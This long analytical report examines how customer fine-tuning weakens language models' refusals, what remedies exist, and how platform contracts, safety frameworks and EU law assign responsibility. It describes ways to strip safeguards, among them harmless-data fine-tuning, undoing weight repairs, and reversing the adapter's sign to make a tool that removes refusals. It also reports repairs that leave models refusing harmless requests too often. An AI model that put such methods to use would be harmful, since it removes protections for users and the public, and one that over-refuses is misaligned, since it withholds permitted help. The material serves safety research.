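Other methods restrict changes to the parts of the model that seem to matter for refusals. Constrained supervised fine-tuning, from Qi, Panda and colleagues, protects the first few tokens of an answer. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), it kept models safe but substantially reduced maths accuracy. Safe LoRA projects an adapter's changes onto directions associated with safety. It preserved some safety after maths training but failed completely on two classification tasks. When Alssum and colleagues tested Safe LoRA with film reviews and 10 per cent harmful data, it reduced the attack success rate only from 78.3 to 72.4 per cent.

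Results for the same method can differ between studies. Lisa, which also uses safety examples during fine-tuning, was among the best methods in Alssum and colleagues' experiments with harmful data. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) ran many remedies through the same tests in *SafeTune*, where Lisa and six other constrained methods barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning. These seven methods did not carry over between model families, with refusal rates of 22 per cent or less. A customer or platform would therefore need to test a remedy on the exact base model and kind of data it plans to use.

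*Panacea* (2025) finds that mainstream defences fail as the number of training steps grows. It also finds that adding random changes to the finished weights restored refusals but made the model worse at its task.

### Training without the safety prompt

A safety prompt is a system message that tells the model to be helpful but refuse harmful requests. Customers would normally train with the same system message they plan to use, but Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the safety prompt out during training and adding it when the model is in use.

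After maths training with the safety prompt, Llama-2-7b-Chat answered 18.1 per cent of DirectHarm4 requests harmfully when tested with the same prompt. Training without the prompt and using it only in the test reduced the rate to 1.1 per cent, but also lowered maths accuracy from 33.5 to 30.0 per cent. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, the same change reduced the harmful rate from 27.0 to 4.5 per cent and hardly affected maths accuracy (73.1 and 72.4 per cent). The original GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmful rate of 0.75 per cent, so the method prevented most of the increase but not all of it.

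Lyu and colleagues say they don't fully understand why this works. Perhaps a model trained with the prompt learns to answer everything when the prompt is present, so the prompt stops working as a signal to be careful. The advice conflicts with Microsoft's warning that a derivative may perform differently with another system message, so the bank would have to retest the assistant's ordinary answers.

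*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, endorses restoring the prompt and also describes a related method, BackdoorAlign. The provider adds safety examples to the customer's file, each beginning with the same secret string of 150 random tokens, and then puts that string in front of every request to the fine-tuned model. A platform could enforce this method because the customer never sees the string and so cannot leave it out. Eleven safety examples were enough to bring safety close to its original level with almost no loss in task performance.

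### Repairing finished weights

Task arithmetic repairs a derivative without further training on the customer's data. It takes the weights of a version with extra safety training, subtracts the base model's weights, and adds a multiple α of the difference to the derivative:

θ_repaired = θ_derivative + α (θ_extra-safe − θ_base).

Seth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, which cut its refusal rate on one test from 87.0 to 57.5 per cent. A repair method called task arithmetic, applied at a strength of α = 0.2, raised the rate to 72.0 per cent in under three seconds, and the score on medical exam questions fell only from 50.6 to 50.0 per cent. At full strength, the same repair cut the refusal rate to 13.5 per cent and the exam score to 20.7 per cent.

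Their other case is close to the bank's. A team fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. General refusals fell by only four points, but the assistant stopped refusing prompts that invited unlawful discrimination, and 96 per cent of its answers to them gave reasons such as sex or religion, up from 67 per cent. After a weight repair and an adjustment to the model's internal states during use, the figure was still 83 per cent. (The percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests a test of 24 prompts. If so, the combined repair changed the result for three of them.)

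A high refusal rate after a repair may also mean that the model now refuses too much. A derivative of Llama-3.2-3B trained on code refused 13.6 per cent of harmful requests. A method that trains the model away from harmful answers raised this to 99.1 per cent, above the base model's 78.1 per cent.

### The Safety Direction Adapter

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, proposed a repair that needs only the base model and the derivative. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the base model, record its internal state just before each answer, and subtract the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the safety direction v. In their main version, each layer has its own direction. The adapter then changes a weight matrix W by

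ΔW = λ v (vᵀW).

This multiplies the matrix's output along v by 1 + λ and leaves the output perpendicular to v unchanged. With λ = 0.2, an output of 0.5 along v becomes 0.6. Finding the directions for a small base model takes one or two minutes on a single older processor, and the same adapter fits every derivative with the same architecture.

The team tested it on derivatives that others had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A search in January 2026 found 2,688 derivatives of four small base models. The team kept those whose documentation mentioned fine-tuning or safety, had a language model grade how complete the documentation was, and picked a varied set by hand. The set included twelve models for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, some of which their makers had deliberately made unsafe. One of the eight "Llama derivatives" is the model as it was before Meta's instruction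 training. The sample can't show how common erosion is among published models.

| Average | Llama 3.2 1B: base | Derivatives | With adapter | Qwen3 1.7B: base | Derivatives | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 44.2% | 49.1% | 40.7% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 31.8% |
| Cyber misuse requests answered | 39.0% | 43.9% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 39.9% | 31.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 72.6% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 53.6% | 73.7% | 75.6% |
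| General ability score | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The Llama derivatives answered harmful requests 4.9 points more often than the base model. The difference falls to 3.1 points without one model that is not a true derivative because it predates Meta's instruction training. Among the others, the largest loss of refusals was 14.2 points, in a model trained on Nvidia's content-safety data. The Qwen derivatives lost no refusals on average, but they had become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, and the adapter slightly increased that tendency.

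For Llama, the adapter more than reversed the average loss, with little change elsewhere. But a general score of 7.3 out of 100 is too low for the test to have detected much further damage. The adapter also lowered the overall score of three of the eight Llama models. On four derivatives of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, it cut harmful answers from 47.3 to 41.7 per cent but raised refusals of harmless requests from 58.9 to 66.5 per cent.

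The scores are also unreliable, because the three language models that judged each answer agreed unanimously on only 22 per cent of them. Using only one judge could turn the improvement on the small models into a loss. Han and Takahashi say their figures indicate the direction of the effect more than its size. Every test included a system message telling the model to refuse unsafe requests, so the results may not apply to a product with a different message.

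### Content filters as a backstop

A content filter still works after fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. In the invented example from the start, the bank's base model answered 3 per cent of harmful requests and its derivative answered 18 per cent. If a filter stops 80 per cent of those answers, users still receive harmful answers to 0.6 per cent of harmful requests from the base model and 3.6 per cent from the derivative. The derivative's rate is still six times as high.

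The calculation assumes that the filter catches the derivative's harmful answers as easily as the base model's. *HyperSafe* (2026) argues that generic filters may miss failures specific to one fine-tuned model. If many of the bank's harmful answers were politely worded fraud and the filter stopped only half of them, 9 per cent would get through. The paper proposes running a small network beside the derivative that controls whether it answers.

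The filter also stops protecting the derivative model when a customer runs it outside the platform. Hossain and colleagues note that remedies applied during or after training likewise depend on a provider being in control. Once open weights are circulating, only defences built into the base model remain, and those did badly in their tests.

### Who could apply each remedy

None of these methods requires staff to read customer data, though some need software to process the training file or live requests. They differ more in their other requirements and in how easily a customer could bypass them.

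| Remedy | What the platform needs | How a customer could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened base model | A developer who trains it that way | Heavier fine-tuning |
| Added refusals, DER, A-GEM | Safety examples, which it could write itself | A later job without the remedy |
| LwF | The base model's weights | A later job without the remedy |
| MagMax | The model from before safety training, usually held only by the developer | A later job without the remedy |
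| Task arithmetic | The base model and a version with extra safety training | Subtracting the change, with access to the weights |
| Safety prompt | Control of the system message | Leaving the prompt out |
| BackdoorAlign | Control of training and of requests in use | Running the weights elsewhere |
| Safety Direction Adapter | The base model's weights | Detaching it, with access to the weights |
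| Content filter | Control of the service | Changing its settings where allowed, or running the weights elsewhere |

Managed fine-tuning prevents several of these workarounds, because the platform keeps the weights and can reapply the remedy after every job. If the Safety Direction Adapter became public, people could reverse its sign to make a tool for removing refusals, so Han and Takahashi plan to release the adapters in stages after a misuse review.

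### Use on commercial platforms

The clearest documented use of data mixing is on Amazon's own models. Customers who fine-tune Nova through Nova Forge can mix in Amazon's training data, which AWS says includes a category for responsible AI and helps to preserve "safety benefits". AWS's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) gives figures for knowledge and task performance, but not for refusals. With customer data alone, Nova 2 Lite's score on the MMLU exam fell from 0.75 to 0.47. With a quarter of Amazon's data mixed in, it was 0.74, but the gain on the customer's task shrank from 17 points to 12. Nova Forge customers can also adjust how their model handles sensitive content, according to AI News' *Amazon Nova Forge lets enterprises build custom frontier models*, so a customer's model may refuse less because the customer chose that.

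Microsoft and AWS document tests and filters for partner models, but none of the training remedies or weight repairs above. Anthropic did not describe its technique for Claude 3 Haiku. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI takes extra measures, but this is only a guess.

Researchers also tested the remedies on models far smaller or older than those companies now sell. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI launched years ago, is the only commercial model among them. Most of the others have 8 billion weights or fewer, and the largest has 27 billion. In these trials, nobody tested a remedy on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or Llama 3.3 70B, all of which at least some Foundry customers can fine-tune.

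## What contracts and company safety frameworks say about derivatives

Microsoft and AWS don't document a way to restore a partner model's refusals once they have weakened. Their contracts make the customer mostly responsible for noticing the problem, correcting it and answering for any harm. The contracts also deny the developer access to the derivative, which protects the customer's data but prevents the developer from checking whether the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse.

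The details depend on which company sells the base model. The bank could have built its assistant on a GPT model from Foundry, on Claude 3 Haiku from Bedrock while AWS still offered that option, or on a Llama model from either platform.

### A GPT model on Foundry

The bank has a contract with Microsoft for its GPT-4.1-mini assistant and doesn't need one with OpenAI. Only the bank may use the derivative, as Microsoft (2024) promised in a post on data protection. Microsoft's Azure product terms of September 2026 allow the bank to let account holders use the finished assistant, but require it to make sure they follow Microsoft's terms and the law.

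The bank is also responsible for testing. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services requires customers to test their applications "thoroughly, continuously". They must also control inputs and outputs, give users a way to report abuse, and keep a person involved in decisions that could affect someone's finances. A bank that tested its assistant at launch, retrained it six months later and didn't test it again would break the code. But the code doesn't mention refusals, set a pass mark or require a comparison with the base model, so a bank that tested only whether its assistant's answers about mortgages were correct might honestly believe that it had complied.

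Microsoft can, at its sole discretion, cut off a customer that it judges to have broken the code of conduct. To detect abuse, it temporarily stores what users send and what the model answers, and its staff may read whatever the automatic system flags. Some customers opt out of this monitoring with Microsoft's approval, so Microsoft is less likely to notice if their derivatives start refusing fewer harmful requests.

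The code has a narrow exception for customers who need harmful text to train safety systems for their own use. The violence classifier that Ayala described seems to qualify, yet Azure's data check rejected the file, so the automatic check apparently applies different rules from the contract. The exception would not cover the defence ministry that wants fewer refusals, because its model would block less content than before.

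Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* is inconsistent about who is responsible for fine-tuning. It first says that Microsoft shares responsibility for tuning with the customer on a platform like Azure AI, but later says that customers own fine-tuning and the choice of model, and are accountable for the application's safety systems. The contract fits the second statement better, and would presumably count for more than this overview in a dispute.

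### Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock

A customer who fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku accepted two sets of terms, because Anthropic sold the model and AWS ran it. In its service terms of May 2026, AWS gives the customer exclusive use of a derivative and says the model's developer cannot access it. AWS limits its own access to what it needs to run the service or obey the law. A safety test presumably counts as running the service. Customers may not try to extract a model's weights, so only AWS could perform most of the weight repairs described earlier.

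AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms of August 2025. Under these terms, the bank owned the model's answers and had to judge whether they suited its purpose, including whether a person should review them first. It also had to warn users that factual statements in the answers might be false. Anthropic supplied the service "as is". Apart from indemnities, it limited its liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months, so a bank that had paid $20,000 in that period could recover at most that amount.

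AWS also has a responsible AI policy, which covers partner models as well as its own. The policy makes customers and their users responsible for all advice given and actions taken based on the service (AWS, 2025). A customer that uses AI for consequential decisions, such as lending or financial advice, must assess the risks, test the system and arrange human oversight. This rule would probably cover the bank's assistant once it advised people on mortgages, but probably not a shop's assistant that answers questions about deliveries, even though the latter's refusals could weaken just as much.

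The same policy forbids customers to intentionally circumvent safety filters, so a customer who weakens safeguards by accident does not breach that rule. It also forbids customers to prompt models to act in ways that violate AWS's policies, which is what a refusal test does. AWS presumably does not intend to ban this testing, since the policy requires it elsewhere, but a cautious customer might want written confirmation before sending 500 harmful requests.

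Both companies could suspend the bank. Anthropic could do so if it reasonably believed that the bank or any of its users was breaking Anthropic's usage policy, and it accepted no liability for the resulting losses. But Anthropic would have struggled to detect a violation, because AWS may share usage information with a developer but not the customer's content. In the European version of its abuse detection page, AWS also says that it does not pass retained requests and answers to developers.

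### Llama on either platform

Meta runs neither Foundry nor Bedrock, yet some of its conditions stay with a Llama model on both.

On Foundry, Meta can enforce several extra terms directly against the customer. Microsoft's model-specific terms require the customer to indemnify Meta (meaning cover its costs) for any third-party claim related to the customer's use of Llama, whether or not the customer broke a rule. If a fraudster got the bank's Llama derivative to write a scam letter and the victim sued Meta, the bank would have to cover Meta's costs, even if weak safety training in the base model was partly to blame. Mistral's terms on the same platform are milder, since the customer pays only for claims about use that violates the terms.

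Meta's terms for Llama on Foundry are more specific about how derivatives are branded than about their safeguards. A product that uses Llama or a derivative, including a model trained on Llama's answers, must display "Built with Llama". Meta also forbids uses that risk death or injury, such as weapons development, but it doesn't require customers to preserve or measure the model's refusals.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 applies on Bedrock, where AWS treats the model as third-party content. The licence lets customers own the modifications they make and offers no warranty. Meta's acceptable use policy, which is part of the licence, forbids customers to hide known dangers of their system from users. This gives customers an incentive not to test their derivatives, because a bank that finds an attack success rate of 18 per cent has a danger to disclose, but could have said it knew of none if it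 had never run the test.

According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, the licence for a model in the older Foundry portal's catalogue also determines how far the developer is accountable for the model and its outputs. Customers can't download their derivatives from this service. Microsoft may tell the developer who the customer is and how much it uses the model, but doesn't share prompts or answers.

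A developer can impose more conditions through its licence. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, defines derivatives to include fine-tuned versions in its terms on Foundry. Customers must either filter the images or review them for unlawful content before distributing them, and they must not degrade the model's content protections. They must also indemnify Black Forest Labs for claims arising from fine-tuning. A developer of language models could write similar conditions, but they would be hard to enforce because the developer can't see the derivative.

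*Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that in June Microsoft moved the developers' conditions from its product terms to a documentation page. Microsoft can now change them without the usual monthly notice, so customers have to watch for changes. In the same update, Microsoft also extended its code of conduct to every model on Foundry, including those other companies sell there, so a customer can't avoid the testing duty by choosing another developer's model.

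The derivatives that customers can still create on Bedrock come with fewer conditions but little legal protection. AWS itself sells Qwen3 32B, under Alibaba's permissive open licence. AWS's responsible AI policy still applies, but neither Alibaba's licence nor AWS's indemnity would protect the bank if someone sued over one of the model's answers.

### Indemnities after fine-tuning

Several sellers promise to defend customers against intellectual property lawsuits, chiefly claims that a model's output copies someone else's work. These promises don't cover claims by people who lose money because an assistant gave dangerous advice or helped a fraudster. So even a full indemnity of this kind wouldn't protect a customer in the cases where weakened refusals matter most.

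Fine-tuning often narrows the cover as well:

| Company | What it promises to cover | After the customer fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, for OpenAI models | Claims over the model's output | The published conditions don't exclude derivatives; the customer's own training data are not covered |
| Anthropic, on Bedrock | Claims over paid use of Claude, its training data or its output | No cover to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's changes or data |
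| Cohere, on Bedrock | Claims over the model; copyright claims over its output | Copyright cover for output is lost if the claim resulted from fine-tuning |
| Mistral, on Foundry | Claims over the model | No cover to the extent that a claim arises from someone else's changes |
| AWS | Claims over the output of its own listed services | No cover if the infringement would not have happened without fine-tuning |
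| Meta, on Foundry | Nothing | The customer indemnifies Meta |

AWS's rule requires comparing the derivative with the base model, which the customer never used. Suppose a newspaper complains that a bank's derivative of Amazon's Nova reproduced one of the newspaper's articles. If the base model gives the same text from the same prompt, the bank has a good argument that fine-tuning made no difference. If the article was in the bank's training file, AWS would probably refuse to pay. Answers vary by chance, so a single attempt wouldn't prove much either way. The bank should keep its training file and prompts as evidence.

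AWS's list contains no partner models. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, AWS added three services to the list in August 2026, all of them its own.

Microsoft's position on fine-tuned GPT models is less clear. When it extended its copyright commitment to Azure OpenAI in 2023, a spokesperson said that the policy applied to Microsoft's training data and not to a customer's, according to a TechCrunch report republished by AIPressRoom. This most likely means that a fine-tuned model is still covered for material the base model had already learned.

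To keep that cover, the bank must meet the conditions in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The system message must tell the model to avoid copyright infringement. The bank must test for copied text, fix any serious problem and keep the report. For general writing tasks, it must also leave on the filters for protected text and for attempts to override the model's instructions. The system message works only if the derivative obeys it, and fine-tuning can make the derivative less likely to do so. None of the required tests covers refusals, so the bank could meet every condition without knowing how the model handles requests for phishing emails.

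Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses Microsoft's licensing, expected few customers to meet the conditions. Microsoft revised the page in March 2026, and SAMexpert later listed a further change to the commitment, so the details may have changed again.

### Frontier safety frameworks

The large developers also publish frontier safety frameworks. These policies describe how a company will test its most capable models for extreme risks, mainly that a model could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and what the company will do if a model passes a danger threshold. The frameworks began as voluntary commitments, but since January 2026 California has required large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. A bank still can't enforce a framework as it could a contract. Companies revise their frameworks often, so current versions may differ from the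 2025 ones.

In these frameworks, fine-tuning is mostly a way to test what a model could do if someone misused it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company tests a version of the model that rarely refuses the relevant questions, and adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also call for tests without the usual safety training and take account of what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning. Testing under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) includes fine-tuning a model to improve the dangerous skill being tested. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) is less specific and refers to preparing the test version with the tools an attacker might use.

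This approach gives some protection when fine-tuning weakens safeguards. If a model can't help much with a biological weapon even when it refuses nothing, a bank that accidentally removes its refusals hasn't created a new danger of that kind. The reasoning fails if the model learns the missing skill from the customer's data, which could happen with a virology laboratory's records but not with bank chats. It also doesn't cover everyday fraud, harassment or bad financial advice, because models are already capable enough to do harm in those areas. Meta's framework counts widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams among its catastrophic outcomes, but a bank's assistant that helps with a few scam letters would fall far short of that.

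None of the 2025 versions of the frameworks requires a new assessment when a customer creates a derivative. OpenAI's comes closest, because it lists enabling fine-tuning among the changes that can make an earlier assessment out of date. That would lead to one assessment when OpenAI opens a model to customers for fine-tuning, but no more when those customers create thousands of derivatives. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) includes among its safety measures training Amazon's models to withstand malicious fine-tuning by customers. The framework covers Amazon's own models, so this commitment doesn't extend to the Llama or Qwen models on Bedrock.

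Anthropic was the most explicit about models that a partner hosts. It committed to documenting how models that need its stricter "ASL-3" protections would meet that standard even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. The commitment never applied to Claude 3 Haiku, the only Claude model that Bedrock customers could fine-tune, because it was below that level.

### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

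OpenAI ran the most direct test of a fine-tuned model's dangers before it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can download these models, so OpenAI had to assume someone would try to make them as harmful as possible. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to maximise its abilities in biology and cybersecurity.

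The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" danger level in OpenAI's framework. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than open-weight models from other developers, and did not substantially advance what was already available. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

The second comparison is less reassuring than the first. It shows that gpt-oss added little to the danger from other open models, but these models, including gpt-oss, could all still be dangerous. The test result also depends on the methods and tools of 2025, and the weights will still be available to people who have better ones.

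The assessment estimates how capable a determined expert could make the larger gpt-oss model. For a Bedrock customer fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, it matters more how often a derivative trained on ordinary bank chats will help with a scam, which the assessment doesn't estimate. Microsoft's one-prompt experiment on gpt-oss-20b is more informative about refusals, though it also tested a deliberate attempt to weaken them.

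### Who is best placed to prevent harm

There is a good case for holding the bank, as the customer, responsible. It chose the examples, decided that account holders would use the assistant, and profits from it. It also knows what harm would look like in its own business, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI are unlikely to test whether the assistant helps people hide debts from a lender. If the bank has to pay for failures, it also has a reason to look for them.

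Even a customer that chooses the data may not be able to foresee their effect. In the experiments with harmless examples, someone could have read every line without finding anything wrong. Without access to the weights, the bank can still send the same few hundred harmful requests to the base model and the derivative and compare the results. But a customer won't think of testing refusals unless it knows they can weaken, which is why Henderson and colleagues wanted companies to warn customers. Giving that warning takes little effort. Customers also need to be able to run the test without losing their account, since Fraser and colleagues had their account flagged for running such a test.

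The platform can see more than anyone else, since it holds the file, the settings, the base model and the derivative. It can also test far more cheaply. If 10,000 customers each spent $500 of staff time on a refusal test, the total would be $5 million. Running ten of the $1 audits by Egler and colleagues on every job would cost the platform about $100,000. With the 1 per cent false-alarm rate and the 100 harmful jobs assumed earlier, it would also have to review about 150 flagged jobs, adding $75,000 at $500 each. The audits would still miss about half of the deliberate attacks and wouldn't test for harms specific to banking, so they couldn't replace the customer's own tests.

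Platforms can reply that they don't know what a customer intends. A moderation company and a criminal may upload similar files, and a platform that had to pay for every harmful answer might reject both, or offer fine-tuning only to large customers it knows well. This is a strong objection to making platforms liable for all harm, but a much weaker one to making them test the model before and after fine-tuning and give the customer the score, since that requires no judgement about anyone's intentions. Confidentiality isn't a major obstacle either, because Microsoft already tests derivatives of OpenAI models in a private workspace.

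Developers can't inspect derivatives under the current terms, but they could test how fine-tuning affects their own models before any customer uploads a file. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. A developer could also fine-tune its model on ordinary data, such as customer service chats, medical questions and legal documents, and publish how far its refusal rate fell. One set of experiments would serve every customer and require no private data. Results vary so much with the data and settings that an average could mislead, and a bank with unusual examples would still need its own test. But before choosing between GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, the bank could at least find out which tends to lose more refusals.

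## What law and official guidance say about whoever modifies a model

The bank may be well placed to test whether its assistant still refuses harmful requests, but the law seldom requires it to. The EU's AI Act and the American state laws on advanced models put most safety duties on companies that train very large models, and an ordinary fine-tuning job is far too small to count. The bank is more likely to become responsible for the product it builds, depending on what that product does and whom it harms. (Lawyers call a company that changes someone else's model or system a modifier.)

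### The one-third test

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. GPT-4.1-mini is a general-purpose model because it can do many tasks, and the bank's assistant is a system built on it. The provider of a general-purpose model is normally the company that developed it and put it on the EU market. The provider must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

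The Act doesn't specify when a modifier takes over these duties, as the law firm analysis Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. A modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses the computation spent on training:

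C_modification > C_base / 3.

If a modifier doesn't know the base model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a base model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one without.

Even a modifier above the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them, and its copyright policy and public summary have to cover only that data. If the base model carries systemic risk, the modifier must also test the new model, reduce its risks and notify the Commission.

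The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models, require a recall and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the one-third test, because that test is in the guidelines.

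### The test applied to a 70-billion-parameter model

For some dense large language models, which use all their weights for every token, the guidelines approximate training computation as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of tokens processed in training. Suppose the bank fine-tunes Llama 3.3 70B on 10,000 conversations of about 330 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes roughly 10 million tokens. The job takes 6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Meta trained the base model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of which is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The bank would have to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the limit.

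| What the bank knows about a 70-billion-parameter base model | Limit (operations) | Tokens needed to reach it | Multiple of the bank's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion | 500,000 |
| Computation unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion | 7,900 |
| Computation unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion | 790,000 |

The number of parameters cancels out when the base model's computation is known, so the test in effect compares amounts of text. To reach the threshold, the bank would need a third as many tokens as the developer used. The guidelines accept estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, but the bank is so far from the threshold that this makes no practical difference.

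OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-4.1-mini, so the bank can't use this formula for its assistant. It can instead use the guidelines' other method, which multiplies the number of processors by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. At 50% utilisation and the Nvidia H100 peak speed from an example in the guidelines, the lowest limit in the table corresponds to about 18,700 processor-hours. A three-hour job would need more than 6,000 processors to reach that limit.

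A model's refusals can collapse long before fine-tuning reaches the amount of training that would make somebody a provider. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, 100 harmless examples were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with most harmful requests. At around 100 tokens per example and five passes, that is 50,000 tokens, about a hundred-millionth of the threshold. A lower threshold would not track the damage much better. Fraser and colleagues found that training on one set of answers severely weakened safeguards, while a similar amount of training on answers the model had written itself hardly weakened them.

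### The Commission's reasons

The European Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose this measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size with the amount of training data. A relative limit also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computation.

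The European Commission expects a modification above the limit to use a lot of new data, which matters for copyright and for the public summary. It also expects such a modification to change systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It concedes that few modifications exceed the limit today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* adds an economic reason, which is to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive burden.

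These are good reasons for a rule about documentation. A shop that fine-tunes a model on 500 product questions has little to add to the original provider's documentation, and making it write a full technical file would help nobody. The reasoning is weaker for systemic risk, because it seems to depend on the original provider being able to foresee what smaller modifications will do. The provider can foresee that some customers will weaken the model's refusals, but not which ones, and the experiments show that small fine-tuning jobs can have large effects that vary with the data, the settings and the model.

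The Commission could base the test on behaviour instead of computation, for example by making a modifier responsible if the attack success rate rises by more than a fixed amount. A company would then have to run a safety test to find out whether it had any safety duties, whereas it can estimate computation before training starts. This would be a real burden for a small customer working alone, but would add little work for a platform that already tests each derivative before deployment.

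The guidelines leave some room for such an approach, because the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, and exceeding one third is only an indication of that. A regulator could argue that someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk has significantly changed that risk, however little computation it took. The FAQ leaves less room, because it states that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they pass the one-third limit. A customer who relied on the FAQ could fairly complain if the Commission later took the broader view.

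### Who counts as the modifier in managed fine-tuning

It isn't certain that the bank, which chooses the examples but never holds the weights, is the modifier. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this depends on the case, and control over the weights may be an important factor when a customer fine-tunes through an online service.

On OpenAI's own service, OpenAI is both the original provider and the company that controls the weights. If that makes it the modifier, the derivative is arguably part of the original model's life cycle, because under the guidelines any later development by the provider counts as the same model. OpenAI's duties would then extend to the derivative. Whether those duties include a safety test would still depend on whether the base model carries systemic risk.

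It is harder to tell who the modifier is on Foundry, because Microsoft controls the weights but OpenAI developed the model. The footnote distinguishes the original provider from a "downstream actor" but doesn't mention a platform between the two. The modifier could be Microsoft or the bank, and in either case the fine-tuning job would be far below the one-third limit.

### Substantial changes to high-risk systems

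The amount of computation is irrelevant for systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring people, marking exams and assessing creditworthiness. Under *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk, official text as amended), another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

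A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original safety assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. The high-risk requirements cover risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but don't specifically mention refusals.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests changes that official guidance might count as relevant, including fine-tuning on different data, replacing a system's guardrails and changing its safety thresholds. These are proposals, and the Commission is still preparing its own guidelines on substantial modification. Microsoft is among the companies that supported the series in which the paper appears.

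Two features of the rule could weaken it for models that customers retrain often. A provider can describe future retraining in the first assessment, and changes planned there may not count as substantial. CERRE notes that this gives providers a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment. EU guidance on product rules also lets a company skip tests of anything a modification doesn't affect. It's hard to know which behaviours fine-tuning has left unchanged without testing them, so this approach works less well for a model than for a machine with a new motor.

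The European Union's July 2026 amendments (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) made the original provider's duty to help the new provider more specific. Where relevant, the original provider must supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A model's tendency to stop refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning seems to be a known failure mode. But the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly stated that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so a sentence in the terms of use can remove the duty.

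The amendments also delayed the high-risk rules. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI safety components in regulated products. They generally cover systems already in service on those dates only if the systems' design changes significantly afterwards.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product. The directive takes effect through national laws and covers products that companies market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If the bank substantially changes an older assistant by retraining it in 2027, the new version probably falls under the new rules.

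A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as the manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no test of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The amount of computation does not matter, so even a very small fine-tuning job could meet this definition if the model loses its refusals. The bank is probably the manufacturer of the assistant anyway, because it developed it, and the base model would then be a component.

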